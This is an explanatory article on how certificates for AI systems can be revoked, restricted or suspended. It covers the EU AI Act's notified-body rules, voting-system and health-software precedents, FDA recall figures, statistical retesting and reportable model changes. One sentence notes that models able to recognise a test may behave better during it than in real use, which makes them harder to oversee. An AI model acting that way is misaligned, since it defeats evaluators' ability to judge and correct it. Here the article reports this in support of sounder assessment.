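# Revoking safety certificates for AI systems: grounds, remediation windows and public registries

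## What an AI safety certificate is and who can revoke it

An AI safety certificate is a document in which an independent organisation attests that an AI system, or the company that supplies it, meets a named standard or legal requirement. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines certification similarly and notes that it typically results in a mark or label. Buyers, investors and insurers use certificates in place of inspections that few of them could carry out themselves. Revocation is a decision to end a certificate permanently, usually made by the organisation that issued it.

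Revocation exists because an assessor examines a system at one point in time, but the certificate remains valid for years. During those years the vendor (the company that supplies the system) keeps working on it, and the deployers (the organisations that use it in their own work) learn how it behaves outside the test room. There are three main grounds for revoking a certificate: a serious fault is found that puts the system outside the standard, the vendor changed the system without telling the organisation that certified it, or the vendor obtained the certificate with false information.

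The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives revocation a legal basis for some AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, if a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the body that issued the certificate must suspend, withdraw or restrict it, in proportion to the problem, unless the vendor fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and an appeal procedure must be available. Article 44 names only one ground, that a system "no longer meets the requirements", so revoking a certificate over a secret change or a false statement would require either showing that the system no longer meets them or using another legal basis.

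### The chain from vendor to public authority

The vendor, which the AI Act calls the "provider", applies to a certification body for a certificate. The certification body assesses the system against a standard and issues the certificate. If an EU member state has designated the certification body to assess products under EU law, it is called a notified body.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full amended Act, including the procedure for applying for a certificate. The vendor picks a notified body, sends it the technical documentation and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another one, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. The notified body reads the documentation, can ask for further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the vendor's do not satisfy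 it. It gets access to the training and testing data where its task requires it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient. The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons.

An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada, formally recognises that a certification body is competent, but it does not reassess each certificate. India's national accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) to review bodies that certify companies' AI management. Under the checklist, the certification body keeps authority over its own decisions, including granting, suspending, restoring and withdrawing certificates, and it may not let commercial or financial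 pressure compromise its impartiality. An accreditation body that thinks a certificate is wrong therefore has to act through the certification body, because these rules give it no power to revoke the certificate itself.

Under the AI Act, each member state has a notifying authority, the public authority that designates and monitors notified bodies. *AIA Responsibilities of the MS* (Zenner, 2024) points out that a member state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, so one organisation can handle both accreditation and this oversight. Accreditation and designation remain separate legal steps, however. Accreditation is evidence of a body's competence, while designation allows it to issue certificates under the Act.

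The notifying authority also has an indirect power over certificates. If it restricts, suspends or withdraws a notified body's designation, it must require that body to suspend or withdraw any "unduly issued" certificates. If a member state does not act against an unfit notified body, the European Commission can withdraw the designation.

The power to revoke a certificate usually belongs to the body that issued it, which sometimes acts on a higher authority's orders. In some cases a public authority issues the certificate itself. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products on the market) acts as the notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the Commission a similar role. The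 Commission is to carry out the pre-market assessment of systems that its AI Office supervises, if those systems need third-party assessment. This arrangement involves fewer bodies, but it also means that an authority revoking such a certificate admits its own mistake.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate under the AI Act must give the vendor's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions on its validity, and the data needed to identify the system. The conclusions concern the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The certificate is valid for at most four years for the uses listed in Annex III, and at most five for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The notified body can extend it after reassessing the system.

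A certificate does not have to state the system's version number, but the technical documentation behind it must give the version and its relation to earlier ones. A careful notified body will treat the version as part of the system's identity. This is necessary because two releases of a model under one trade name can behave quite differently, and a deployer whose certificate names only the product cannot tell whether the release on its servers is the one that was tested. When the vendor plans a change that could affect compliance, the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or whether the change is a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment.

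Much of what companies advertise as AI certification does not certify that an AI system is safe. The most common source of confusion is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and controls by which an organisation governs its AI work. In May 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), a certification body, announced such a certificate for a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector. BSI had audited the company's governance, though the announcement's headline, *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), would lead many readers to suppose that an AI system had passed a test. If BSI revoked the certificate, that would mean the company no longer ran its AI work as the standard requires. It would not show whether a given product was safe, and a dangerous product would not automatically lead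 BSI to revoke the certificate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group made a related complaint that some early drafts of such standards, by design, did not specify what "responsible" AI development meant.

Some rules link a company's approval to the approval of its products, as UK aviation law does. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Lindstrand Technologies Limited Model 9T Revocation of Type Certificate Notification* (2026) concerns a manufacturer that lost its approval as a design organisation in December 2023. Without that approval it could not meet the duties of a certificate holder, so the authority had to revoke the product's certificate too. The notice contains no finding that the product was defective. The AI Act partly links the two. A notified body assesses both the vendor's quality management system and the product's technical documentation, and must report the withdrawal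 of either approval. A voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no such link to a product.

Unlike both kinds of certificate, an audit or test report gives no continuing status that can be revoked. It records what the assessor found on a certain date. If the findings turn out to be wrong, the assessor can correct the report or publish a new one, but a reader who downloaded the old one may never learn of the change.

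An AI safety certificate is evidence, whereas a government licence is permission to do something. Whoever loses a licence must stop the licensed activity, but the effect of losing a certificate depends on who required it. If the law makes certification a condition of sale, as the AI Act will for some biometric systems, revocation has nearly the same effect as losing a licence. If only a customer's contract requires it, revocation is a matter between the vendor and that customer.

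### Restriction, suspension, revocation, voiding and expiry

Laws and certification schemes use different words for the same measures, and sometimes the same word for different ones.

| Term | What happens to the certificate | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | It continues, but for fewer uses or versions | "Reducing the scope" in NABCB's checklist |
| Suspension | It loses its effect for a time; the certification body can lift the suspension | The same word in most schemes; NABCB's checklist calls the lifting "restoring" |
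| Revocation | It ends permanently, by decision | "Withdrawal" in the AI Act and in NABCB's checklist; "termination" for US health software; "decertification" for US voting systems |
| Voiding | It counts as invalid from the start, or from the moment of an unauthorised change | No separate measure in Article 44 of the AI Act |
| Expiry | It ends on its end date, with no decision | The end of its "validity" in the AI Act |

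The AI Act uses "withdrawal" for both certificates and AI systems. A notified body withdraws a certificate. The Act defines withdrawing a system as keeping one that is already in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recalling a system as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Article 44 does not order anyone to switch off a system whose certificate has been withdrawn. A hospital's diagnostic software could therefore keep running after losing its certificate, until the vendor, a regulator or the hospital itself acts.

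The main difference between voiding and revoking a certificate is that voiding also cancels some or all of the period in which the certificate was valid. A deployer who relied on the certificate last year may then find that it had no valid certificate at the time, which could affect its contracts and insurance. The AI Act handles certificates that a body should never have issued through suspension and withdrawal, but leaves open how to treat the period before that decision.

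Expiry implies no fault. If a certification body has doubts about a system whose certificate is about to expire, it can avoid a dispute by letting the certificate lapse, and outsiders will see only that it expired.

### How things stand in December 2026

Very few AI certificates with legal force can exist yet. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. The amendment did not postpone the rules on certificates in Article 44, which have applied since 2 August 2026 according to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. Notified bodies therefore have the power to revoke certificates well before the requirements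 that a system would have to fail take effect.

Even after 2027, the power to revoke certificates will cover only some high-risk AI. Annex III lists eight areas, and only the first, biometrics, can involve a notified body. That area covers remote identification of people, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. In the other seven, which include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, the vendor checks its own system and signs its own declaration of conformity. Because no outside body issues a certificate that could be revoked, a regulator that finds a serious fault has to act against the system directly. The Commission can bring these areas under outside assessment later.

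Biometric vendors can also avoid a notified body if they apply harmonised standards, the European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance with the Act, or common specifications from the Commission where available. This option is mostly unavailable at present. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Further delays will mean that more biometric vendors need a certificate. However, a grace period exempts any type of system lawfully on the market before the new dates from certification until its design changes significantly.

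Certifiers are preparing, but they have not completed the last legal step, designation as a notified body. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess all three kinds of biometric system. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* overstated this by describing the company as the first "officially authorized" to do the work. By October the same outlet was reporting that DEKRA had not announced its designation.

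The later report, Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, covers three schemes that BSI launched on 14 October 2026. The biometric scheme follows the AI Act's procedure, but until BSI is designated, it runs as a pilot that helps vendors prepare and has no regulatory force. The second scheme tests applications that run on large language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools, for correctness, consistency and toxicity, and gives the customer an evaluation. The third examines how a vendor manages the risks of a particular product and leads to a certificate and the right to use a BSI mark. BSI could in principle revoke this product-level certificate today, though it rests on voluntary frameworks and does not replace the legal assessment.

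Designations may take a while. Before the July amendment, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that the designation procedures might be able to start in early 2027, and it warned of bottlenecks as the deadlines approach. Lawmakers have since eased the rules for AI in regulated products. Bodies that already assess such products under other EU laws may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them, and they have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

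It is hard to establish whether anyone has yet revoked an AI certificate. A revocation under the AI Act is unlikely so far, because the designation of notified bodies is still at an early stage. A certification body and a vendor can end a voluntary certificate without announcing it, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that none has been revoked. The Act alone will not ensure that withdrawals become public, because Article 45 requires a notified body to report them to its notifying authority and the other notified bodies but does not mention the public.

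Practical experience of revocation comes from older programmes, and two American ones are the closest to AI certification. The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, certifies voting systems, and the Department of Health and Human Services oversees private bodies that certify electronic health record software. These programmes are closer than lift or toy certification because each certificate covers particular versions of a software product that the vendor wants to keep updating, and the deployers (county election offices and hospitals) cannot replace the product overnight if the certificate is revoked. But a certified voting machine should do the same thing with the same ballot until someone installs new software, whereas an AI system can fail on an input that no tester thought of, and a vendor that hosts the system can change it without the deployer noticing. A federal agency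 also backs each of the two programmes, while a private body that certifies AI under a voluntary scheme has only its contract with the vendor.

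## Judging whether a fault found later justifies revocation

A new fault report is only an allegation. The person who sent it may have misused the system, run an uncertified version, or seen a failure that the standard allows. The certification body must reproduce the fault on the certified version, rate its severity and find its cause before it can say whether it has a critical finding. A critical finding means that the system fails a requirement seriously enough to put its certificate in question.

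### From a report to a cause

A useful fault report lets someone else reproduce what happened. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC, 2025) collects reports of voting system faults on a form with fields for the place and type of election, the model, the unit's serial number and a description. The form also records whether this was the official's first election with the system, which helps to distinguish a faulty machine from an inexperienced operator. It is mandatory for manufacturers and optional for election officials. A report about an AI system would also need the exact input and output, the settings, the version and the time, because a hosted system may have changed since the fault occurred.

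Vendors need a definition of what they have to report. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2022), a marked-up draft, defines a malfunction as a failure that impairs the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, unless operator or administrative error alone caused it. The draft cuts the deadline for reporting a malfunction from 15 business days to 48 hours. The definition suits machines that jam or crash, but it fits AI less well because an AI system can give a confident wrong answer while every component works as designed.

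The certification body then tries to reproduce the fault on the exact version it certified, so it must have kept a copy or secured access to one. If the fault appears in the deployer's system but not in the certified version, the vendor may have made an unreported change. Confirming this requires other evidence, such as statistical tests that detect a changed model. Failing to reproduce a fault proves little when the output varies from run to run. A fault that occurs once in 300 runs has about a 72% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, and a laboratory needs about 900 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

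A fault's severity is separate from whether it breaches the standard. Some breaches are harmless, such as a missing page in the documentation. A dangerous fault can also fall outside everything the standard requires, and then the certification body has no nonconformity to act on and the matter falls to a regulator. ONC, the office of the US health department that oversees the certification of health records software, weighs the nature, extent, severity and imminence of a risk, and what anyone is already doing to reduce it. Extent is easy to underrate from a single complaint. If a system handles 50,000 cases a day, one failure per thousand cases means 50 failures a day.

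Investigators usually need the vendor's help to find the cause of a fault. In October 2021, voting equipment in Williamson County, Tennessee, wrongly classified valid ballots as provisional, and officials had to recount by hand to get an accurate result. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC, 2022) opened a formal investigation on 11 January 2022, which included laboratory tests and an on-site examination, and notified the two other states that had certified the same configuration. It found the cause, an error in the scanner's source code, only after the manufacturer, Dominion Voting Systems, sent more information on 14 February. Dominion delivered a fix four days later, and the EAC tested and accepted it.

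The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has since required this kind of analysis in a related programme. Developers of election-supporting technology must complete its *ESTEP Root Cause Analysis* form (2024) when an anomaly could affect equipment in the field, wherever the anomaly first appeared. AI vendors will find such a form harder to fill in because their systems' behaviour comes from training rather than from code that an engineer can read. Certification bodies should therefore expect vaguer answers and more cases with no known cause.

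### What the cause means for the certificate

Rerunning the original tests on the certified version helps narrow down the cause. If the system now fails them, the earlier pass was due to luck or error. If it passes them but fails on the reported inputs, the certification body must check whether those inputs fall within the conditions the certificate covers. If they do, the original tests were probably too narrow.

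If a system never met the standard, its certificate was wrong when it was issued. This is the strongest ground for revocation if the vendor cannot repair the system. The Tennessee error is probably an example, since it lay in the scanner's own code and not in anything the county had done. Such a fault also casts doubt on the test, so the certification body should apply the missing check to every other system that passed the same test. The original evidence is weaker for models that can recognise a test, because they may behave better during it than in use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that such systems are getting harder to oversee in general.

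When the conditions of use change, a certificate remains true for the conditions it describes. This happens when a hospital buys a new scanner, or a school gives young children a reading tutor that the laboratory tested on teenagers. The natural response is to add a restriction stating where the certificate applies. ONC follows a related principle, that it cannot hold a developer responsible for problems that are not reasonably within the developer's ability to influence or control. That defence no longer holds when conditions have changed for everybody. If all fraudsters have adopted new tricks, a certificate that covers a fraud detector only against the old ones is no use to a bank.

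A new attack can defeat a system that nobody has changed. Suppose someone prints a pattern on a pair of glasses that makes a face recognition system accept a stranger. Random trials are a poor measure of this danger, because the pattern may never come up in them and yet work almost every time for whoever wears the glasses. The system still meets a standard that requires it to resist the attacks known at the time of testing, but no longer meets one that requires it to resist attack in general. Even if the vendor has done nothing wrong, there is a good case for restricting or suspending the certificate quickly, because anyone can copy a published attack and several certified products built on one model may share the weakness. The certificate would then be revoked only if the vendor finds no defence. The Election Assistance Commission is preparing for reports of such attacks. A list of changes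 attached to its *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) adds a procedure for vulnerability disclosures to the Commission's certification manual.

If the standards body has raised the standard, the system has not changed and still meets the edition named on its certificate. The Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* covers this case for the federal voting system guidelines. Once an edition becomes a "legacy" standard, manufacturers have to submit systems under the latest one, with exceptions for maintenance. Systems that already hold a certificate keep it, and counties can go on buying them. This protects vendors and counties from sudden loss, but it leaves equipment on sale that might fail the current test. That drawback could be serious for AI, since a standard may change more than once during a four-year certificate. A transition date is usually fairer than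 revocation. But if the standards body raised the standard because it had discovered a danger that the old edition missed, the certification body should treat that danger as a fault and rate its severity like any other.

### How often faults surface after approval

The best figures come from medical devices that contain AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises these devices for sale and keeps records of recalls, in which a company removes or corrects a product it has already sold. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, and a recall does not in itself end the FDA's authorisation. The figures therefore measure how often serious faults are found, not how often an authority revokes an approval.

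Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to recall records in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, of which 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance. That is about double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the FDA's usual route. Because some devices had many recall events, the estimates per device are more useful here. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years were recalled in the first.

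The study could have undercounted or overcounted AI faults. It left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it probably missed many faults in AI software, and it had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. But 27 of the recall events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may have had nothing to do with the AI. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

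In a different count, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), with a median of 1.2 years between approval and recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, so their similar figures don't independently confirm the result. They did find a difference that matters for AI certificates, with companies recalling 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of the standalone software. Either standalone software has fewer serious faults, or its makers repair it with an update and never file a recall.

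Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by the root cause on file, which comes mainly from the manufacturer. Software design accounted for 42%, and changes to software for only about 4%, which suggests that most of the software faults were present when the FDA cleared the device. Ren and colleagues instead examined the problems that users and companies had reported for each device. Usage problems were the most common kind, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Devices with such reports had an estimated 3.3 times the risk of recall, though the plausible range runs from 0.97 to 10.7. Both results can be right, because a design that leads to misuse would count as a design fault in the first study and a usage problem in the second.

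In 23% of the recalls that Chen and colleagues studied, the cause was still listed as under investigation. A certification body that waits until it knows the cause will often act too late.

### How much proof to open a case, and how much to decide it

The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* sets out two stages for handling allegations, an informal inquiry and a formal investigation. The inquiry begins with attributable information from someone who has used or tested the system, or observed the problem. The programme's director checks whether the information is accurate and whether, if true, it would justify decertification. The director can then only close the matter with written reasons or refer it for a formal investigation. One passage of the manual requires the director to conduct the inquiry, but another leaves it to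 the director's discretion.

A formal investigation examines numbered allegations, which the manufacturer can answer in writing. Investigators may interview officials and voters, audit sites, and have an accredited laboratory try to reproduce the failure. The EAC decides each allegation on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning whether it is more likely true than not. The system stays certified unless the EAC makes a final decision to decertify it. The changes listed for version 3.1 do not include any to this procedure.

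The rule that information must be attributable keeps out rumours, which matters a great deal around elections. In an AI scheme, it would also exclude an engineer at the vendor who knows about a fault but will report it only anonymously. An AI scheme should also not copy the definition of a "substantiated" allegation as one where the evidence requires decertification. Under that definition, a laboratory could reproduce a real but minor fault, and the published report would still have to call the allegation unsubstantiated. It would be clearer to record separate findings on whether the fault exists and whether it justifies revocation.

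ONC can intervene on weaker evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *ONC Health IT Certification Program*, it may open a review if it has a "reasonable belief" that certified software may not conform because it may be contributing to a serious risk to health or safety. It may also open one where a private certification body lacks the necessary access or expertise. On the same reasonable belief in a serious risk, ONC can suspend the certificate at any time, so health software, unlike a voting system, can lose its certified status while the case is still open. ONC must determine that the software does not conform before it issues a notice of non-conformity, but the regulation does not specify how sure it must be. Article 44 of the AI Act does not specify this either, so notified bodies will have to choose a standard of proof themselves.

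The decision depends on the harm done by wrongly revoking a good certificate (W) and the harm done by wrongly leaving a bad one in place (L). Revoking is the better choice when the probability that the system is in breach exceeds W / (W + L). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard ("more likely than not"). If leaving a bad certificate in place is four times as harmful, the threshold drops to one fifth. For a system that could kill patients, the preponderance standard would therefore give the vendor's interests too much weight relative to the patients'.

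W may also be large, because a wrongful revocation can ruin a small company and leave hospitals without software they depend on. This is a good reason not to revoke on thin evidence, but a weaker reason not to suspend, because a suspension can be reversed. A sensible scheme would therefore open a case on reasonable belief, suspend on the same belief where the danger is serious, and keep the preponderance standard for revocation. The EAC's rule of leaving the certificate alone until the process ends suits voting machines, which stand idle between elections, better than an AI system that makes decisions every day. In the Tennessee case, 80 days passed between the opening of the formal investigation and the published report.

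A certification body that must prove every fault by itself will lose cases it should win, because the AI vendor holds the logs, the training records and often the only running copy of the system. The health software rules partly solve this by letting ONC propose to end a certificate without first proving the underlying fault if the developer failed to respond in time, gave incomplete information or would not cooperate.

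### Telling a fault from bad luck

A retest can mislead even when it is done correctly. Suppose a certification body has certified an identity-checking system on condition that it rejects at most 1% of genuine users. After complaints, a laboratory retests the certified version and counts 11 wrongful rejections in 500 trials. That is a rate of 2.2%, more than twice the limit, so the system seems to have breached the condition.

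Yet a system whose true rate is exactly 1% would produce 11 or more failures in about 1.3% of such tests. The chance of exactly k failures is C(500, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(500 − k), where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 500. Summing this for k from 0 to 10 gives 98.7%, which leaves 1.3% for 11 or more. If the certification body ran the test once on each of 200 such systems in its registry, an average of 2.6 of them would look like violators by chance. For a system well inside the limit, with a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of 11 or more failures is below one in ten thousand.

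The probability that a flagged system is in breach depends on how many systems in the registry are bad, so the 1.3% is not the probability that the system is within the limit. If 10 of the 200 have a true rate of 2% and the rest are exactly at the limit, one round of testing would flag about four bad systems and two or three good ones, and a flagged system would have about a 62% chance of being in breach. With only two bad systems, the chance falls to 24%, and the same test result no longer meets the preponderance standard. With seven, which is roughly what the first-year recall rate in Lee and colleagues' study would give for 200 systems, it is close to 50%.

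A second, independent test improves the odds, but how much depends on its design.

| Procedure for finding a breach | Expected false findings among 200 systems at exactly 1% | Chance of catching a system with a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more failures in 500 trials | 2.6 | 42% |
| The same result in two separate tests | 0.035 | 17% |
| 11 or more in 500 trials, then 31 or more in 2,000 | 0.035 | 39% |
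| 8 or more in 500 trials, then 31 or more in 2,000 | 0.35 | 74% |

Repeating the same test nearly eliminates false findings but misses most of the bad systems, because a system at 2% has less than an even chance of reaching 11 failures in one test, let alone two. A larger second test protects good vendors equally well and misses far fewer bad systems. The procedure in the last row catches the most bad systems. It sets a low threshold for opening a case and uses the larger test to decide it, much like applying a reasonable-belief standard at the first stage and a preponderance standard at the second. However, about 26 of the 200 systems at the limit would go through the second test needlessly.

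All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble ordinary use. If the laboratory makes 50 attempts with each of ten people, one person whom the system handles badly can account for all 11 failures, and misleading results will occur by chance more often than the table indicates. If it picks cases that resemble the complaints, the failure rate applies only to those cases. The laboratory should also fix the number of trials and the threshold before it starts, because a laboratory that keeps testing until the count looks bad enough will eventually find a compliant system in breach.

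## Which changes to a certified system must be reported

A retest is useful only if the laboratory tests the system that the certificate describes. AI vendors change their products all the time, and most of the changes are harmless or welcome. Reporting rules have to identify the few changes after which the certificate no longer describes the system in use, without making vendors ask permission for every bug fix.

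### The AI Act's rules

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system has gone on the market or into service that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The definition covers any effect on compliance, so read literally it could include a large gain in accuracy as well as a loss.

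In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a system's intended purpose covers its function and also the context and conditions of use that the vendor gives in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A new brochure can therefore count as a modification to the system even if the code is unchanged.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, under which a vendor need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This could reduce the work, but the guide is not binding, and retraining a model affects most aspects of it.

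The duty to report extends beyond changes that meet the definition of a substantial change. Point 4.7 of the European Commission's *Annex VII* page requires the vendor to tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and about any such change that it "otherwise becomes aware of". The notified body then chooses between a new assessment and a supplement, which is valid only as long as the certificate it supplements. Although the notified body decides whether a change is substantial, the vendor first judges whether the change could affect compliance or the intended purpose. A vendor that honestly thinks it could not will not report the change.

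Under point 3.4, the vendor must also report intended changes to its quality management system or to the list of AI systems it covers. A vendor that plans to halve its testing before each release would have to report that plan, even if the product stays the same.

Point 4.7 sets no deadline for the vendor's report or for the notified body's answer. It describes the two outcomes only for "intended changes", so the procedure for a change discovered afterwards is less clear.

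These reporting duties also cover fewer systems than the definition does. A vendor that assesses its own system has no notified body to report to, and it alone judges whether a modification is substantial. For AI in products such as medical devices, Article 43(3) applies point 3 of Annex VII but not point 4.7, so the law on that product governs reports about changes to the device.

### Changes planned in advance

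Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on the market are not substantial modifications if the vendor determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Many AI systems do not learn in use, but their vendors retrain them every few months and ship the result. The words "foreseen or planned" in the definition of a substantial modification probably extend the exemption to those systems, though it is unclear whether they must meet the same documentation condition.

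Annex VII has no matching exemption from the duty to report. Read literally, it requires the vendor to report to the notified body each time a planned retraining could affect compliance, which would remove much of the benefit of planning it. The notified body could resolve this by stating in the certificate's conditions which planned changes the vendor may make without a report.

The FDA has a more developed version of the same idea. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes what makers of AI-enabled medical devices should include in such a plan: the modifications they intend, how they will develop, validate and implement them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the listed modifications without a new submission for each. According to the law firm alert *FDA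 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

The most useful part of the plan is the method. For example, a plan for retraining a device that detects lung nodules could list the scanners that may supply new images, fix a test set of 2,000 scans, and allow a release only if the new version finds at least 94% of the nodules. By approving the plan, the FDA would approve a procedure that can reject a bad update. Article 43(4) requires the vendor to determine and document its changes in advance, but does not itself require a pass mark for each release. Although the FDA does not issue certificates, an AI certification scheme could copy this part of its approach with little adjustment.

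Schnurr observes that vendors can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but saves reassessments later. If it were too broad, no change would count as unplanned, because a plan to "improve the model" covers any change. A notified body should accept a planned change only if the plan sets testable limits.

### The stricter rule for voting systems

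Under version 3.0 of the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) manual, even a minor change to a certified voting system needs an accredited laboratory's endorsement and then the EAC's written approval, so the manufacturer cannot decide alone that a change is too small to matter. A minor software change updates a discrete component, does not alter the counting logic or accuracy, does not harm security or usability, and takes a laboratory less than about 100 hours to review. A change is not minor if it has a "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect performance and compliance.

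The manufacturer must describe the change, explain why it is necessary, and document any effect on election officials who use the system. If the laboratory disagrees that the change is minor, it reclassifies the change as a modification. A laboratory then tests the modification, every subsystem it affects, and the system as a whole. If the EAC approves the result, it issues a new certificate.

Installing an unapproved change is a ground for decertifying the system and suspending the manufacturer's registration. Under the manual, the certificate does not become void automatically, so the EAC still has to decide whether to decertify the system. But the certificate covers only the configuration that the laboratory tested, and a machine with an unapproved change no longer matches it.

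This rule works because voting systems change slowly. The EAC's public list, *Engineering Change Orders* (2025), shows minor changes arriving a few at a time, and one order approved in June 2026 covers 14 releases of a single product. An AI vendor shipping weekly updates would overwhelm this procedure.

### One product, four changes

Suppose a notified body has certified a face recognition system that football stadiums use to spot people banned from matches. The vendor's documents describe it as a system for adults, and the notified body tested it with a fixed decision threshold, the similarity score above which the system raises an alarm. The table lists four changes to this system, with the likely result under the AI Act, the result if the EAC's rules applied to AI, and how far an advance plan could help.

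| Change | AI Act | EAC's rules, by analogy | Advance plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower decision threshold | Report; new assessment if the vendor did not plan it and it affects compliance | Modification, because it affects accuracy | Helps if it sets a tested range |
| Retraining on new data | Report; no new assessment if the vendor planned and documented it | Modification, unless the vendor can show that accuracy is unaffected | Helps most here |
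| New bought-in model | Report; new assessment likely | Modification, like a new model of ballot scanner | Helps if it sets tests that any replacement must pass |
| Use on teenagers | Report; new assessment likely, because the documents specify adults | No clear rule, because the system itself is the same | Helps little until someone has tested the system on teenagers |

Lowering the threshold changes a single number but can matter more than a large rewrite. If the chance of a false alarm rises from 1 in 10,000 spectators to 1 in 2,000, a crowd of 40,000 produces 20 false alarms per match instead of four. The stadium may make this change itself, in a settings menu that the vendor supplied. Schnurr describes a similar case, in which a personnel department lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants, and finds it unclear whether this is a substantial modification. If it is, the deployer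 becomes the provider of a new high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties, but nothing in the Act directly obliges it to tell the original vendor. A vendor can avoid most of these problems by having the notified body test the whole range of thresholds that the menu allows.

Retraining may keep average accuracy steady while making the system worse for some groups. A vendor that checks only the average could conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report. The EAC's idea of a discrete component is also hard to apply to retraining, which can alter every parameter in the model, so no part of the system's behaviour can safely be left out of the retest.

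If a vendor's documentation names the exact version of a bought-in model, replacing that model is clearly a change the vendor did not foresee. If the documentation names only the supplier and the product, the vendor can argue that it always expected upgrades, so notified bodies should insist on the exact version.

Researchers disagree about whether extending a system to a new population requires a new assessment. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists a change of target population among the changes to intended purpose that do. Schnurr finds the case ambiguous when a vendor widens a system's use within one of the Act's listed purposes rather than moving it to another. The definition of intended purpose supports Ferrario and Hatherley when the vendor has named a population, as it has here. If the documents had said only "spectators", they would arguably have covered teenagers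 from the start, so vague documents give the vendor more freedom. The notified body can prevent this by refusing to certify a purpose that does not name the people on whom the system was tested.

### When a supplier changes the model

The stadium vendor may rent its face-matching model from another company, which runs the model on its own servers and can replace it overnight. The replacement could count as a substantial modification as soon as it happens, because the definition does not depend on whether anyone knows about it. But the vendor's duty to report begins only when it learns of the change. Until then, the stadium uses an unassessed system under a certificate that looks valid, and the vendor has not broken its duty to report. Vendors therefore have an incentive not to check for replacements, although statistical tests can often detect them.

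Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies in a supply chain should notify each other of modifications. It requires a supplier of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the vendor on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. That agreement could naturally include advance notice of a new model, but the Act does not mention such notice. Suppliers of general-purpose models must also keep their documentation up to date and make it available to vendors that build on them. This duty does not require suppliers to warn vendors, and it would probably not apply to a model that only matches faces.

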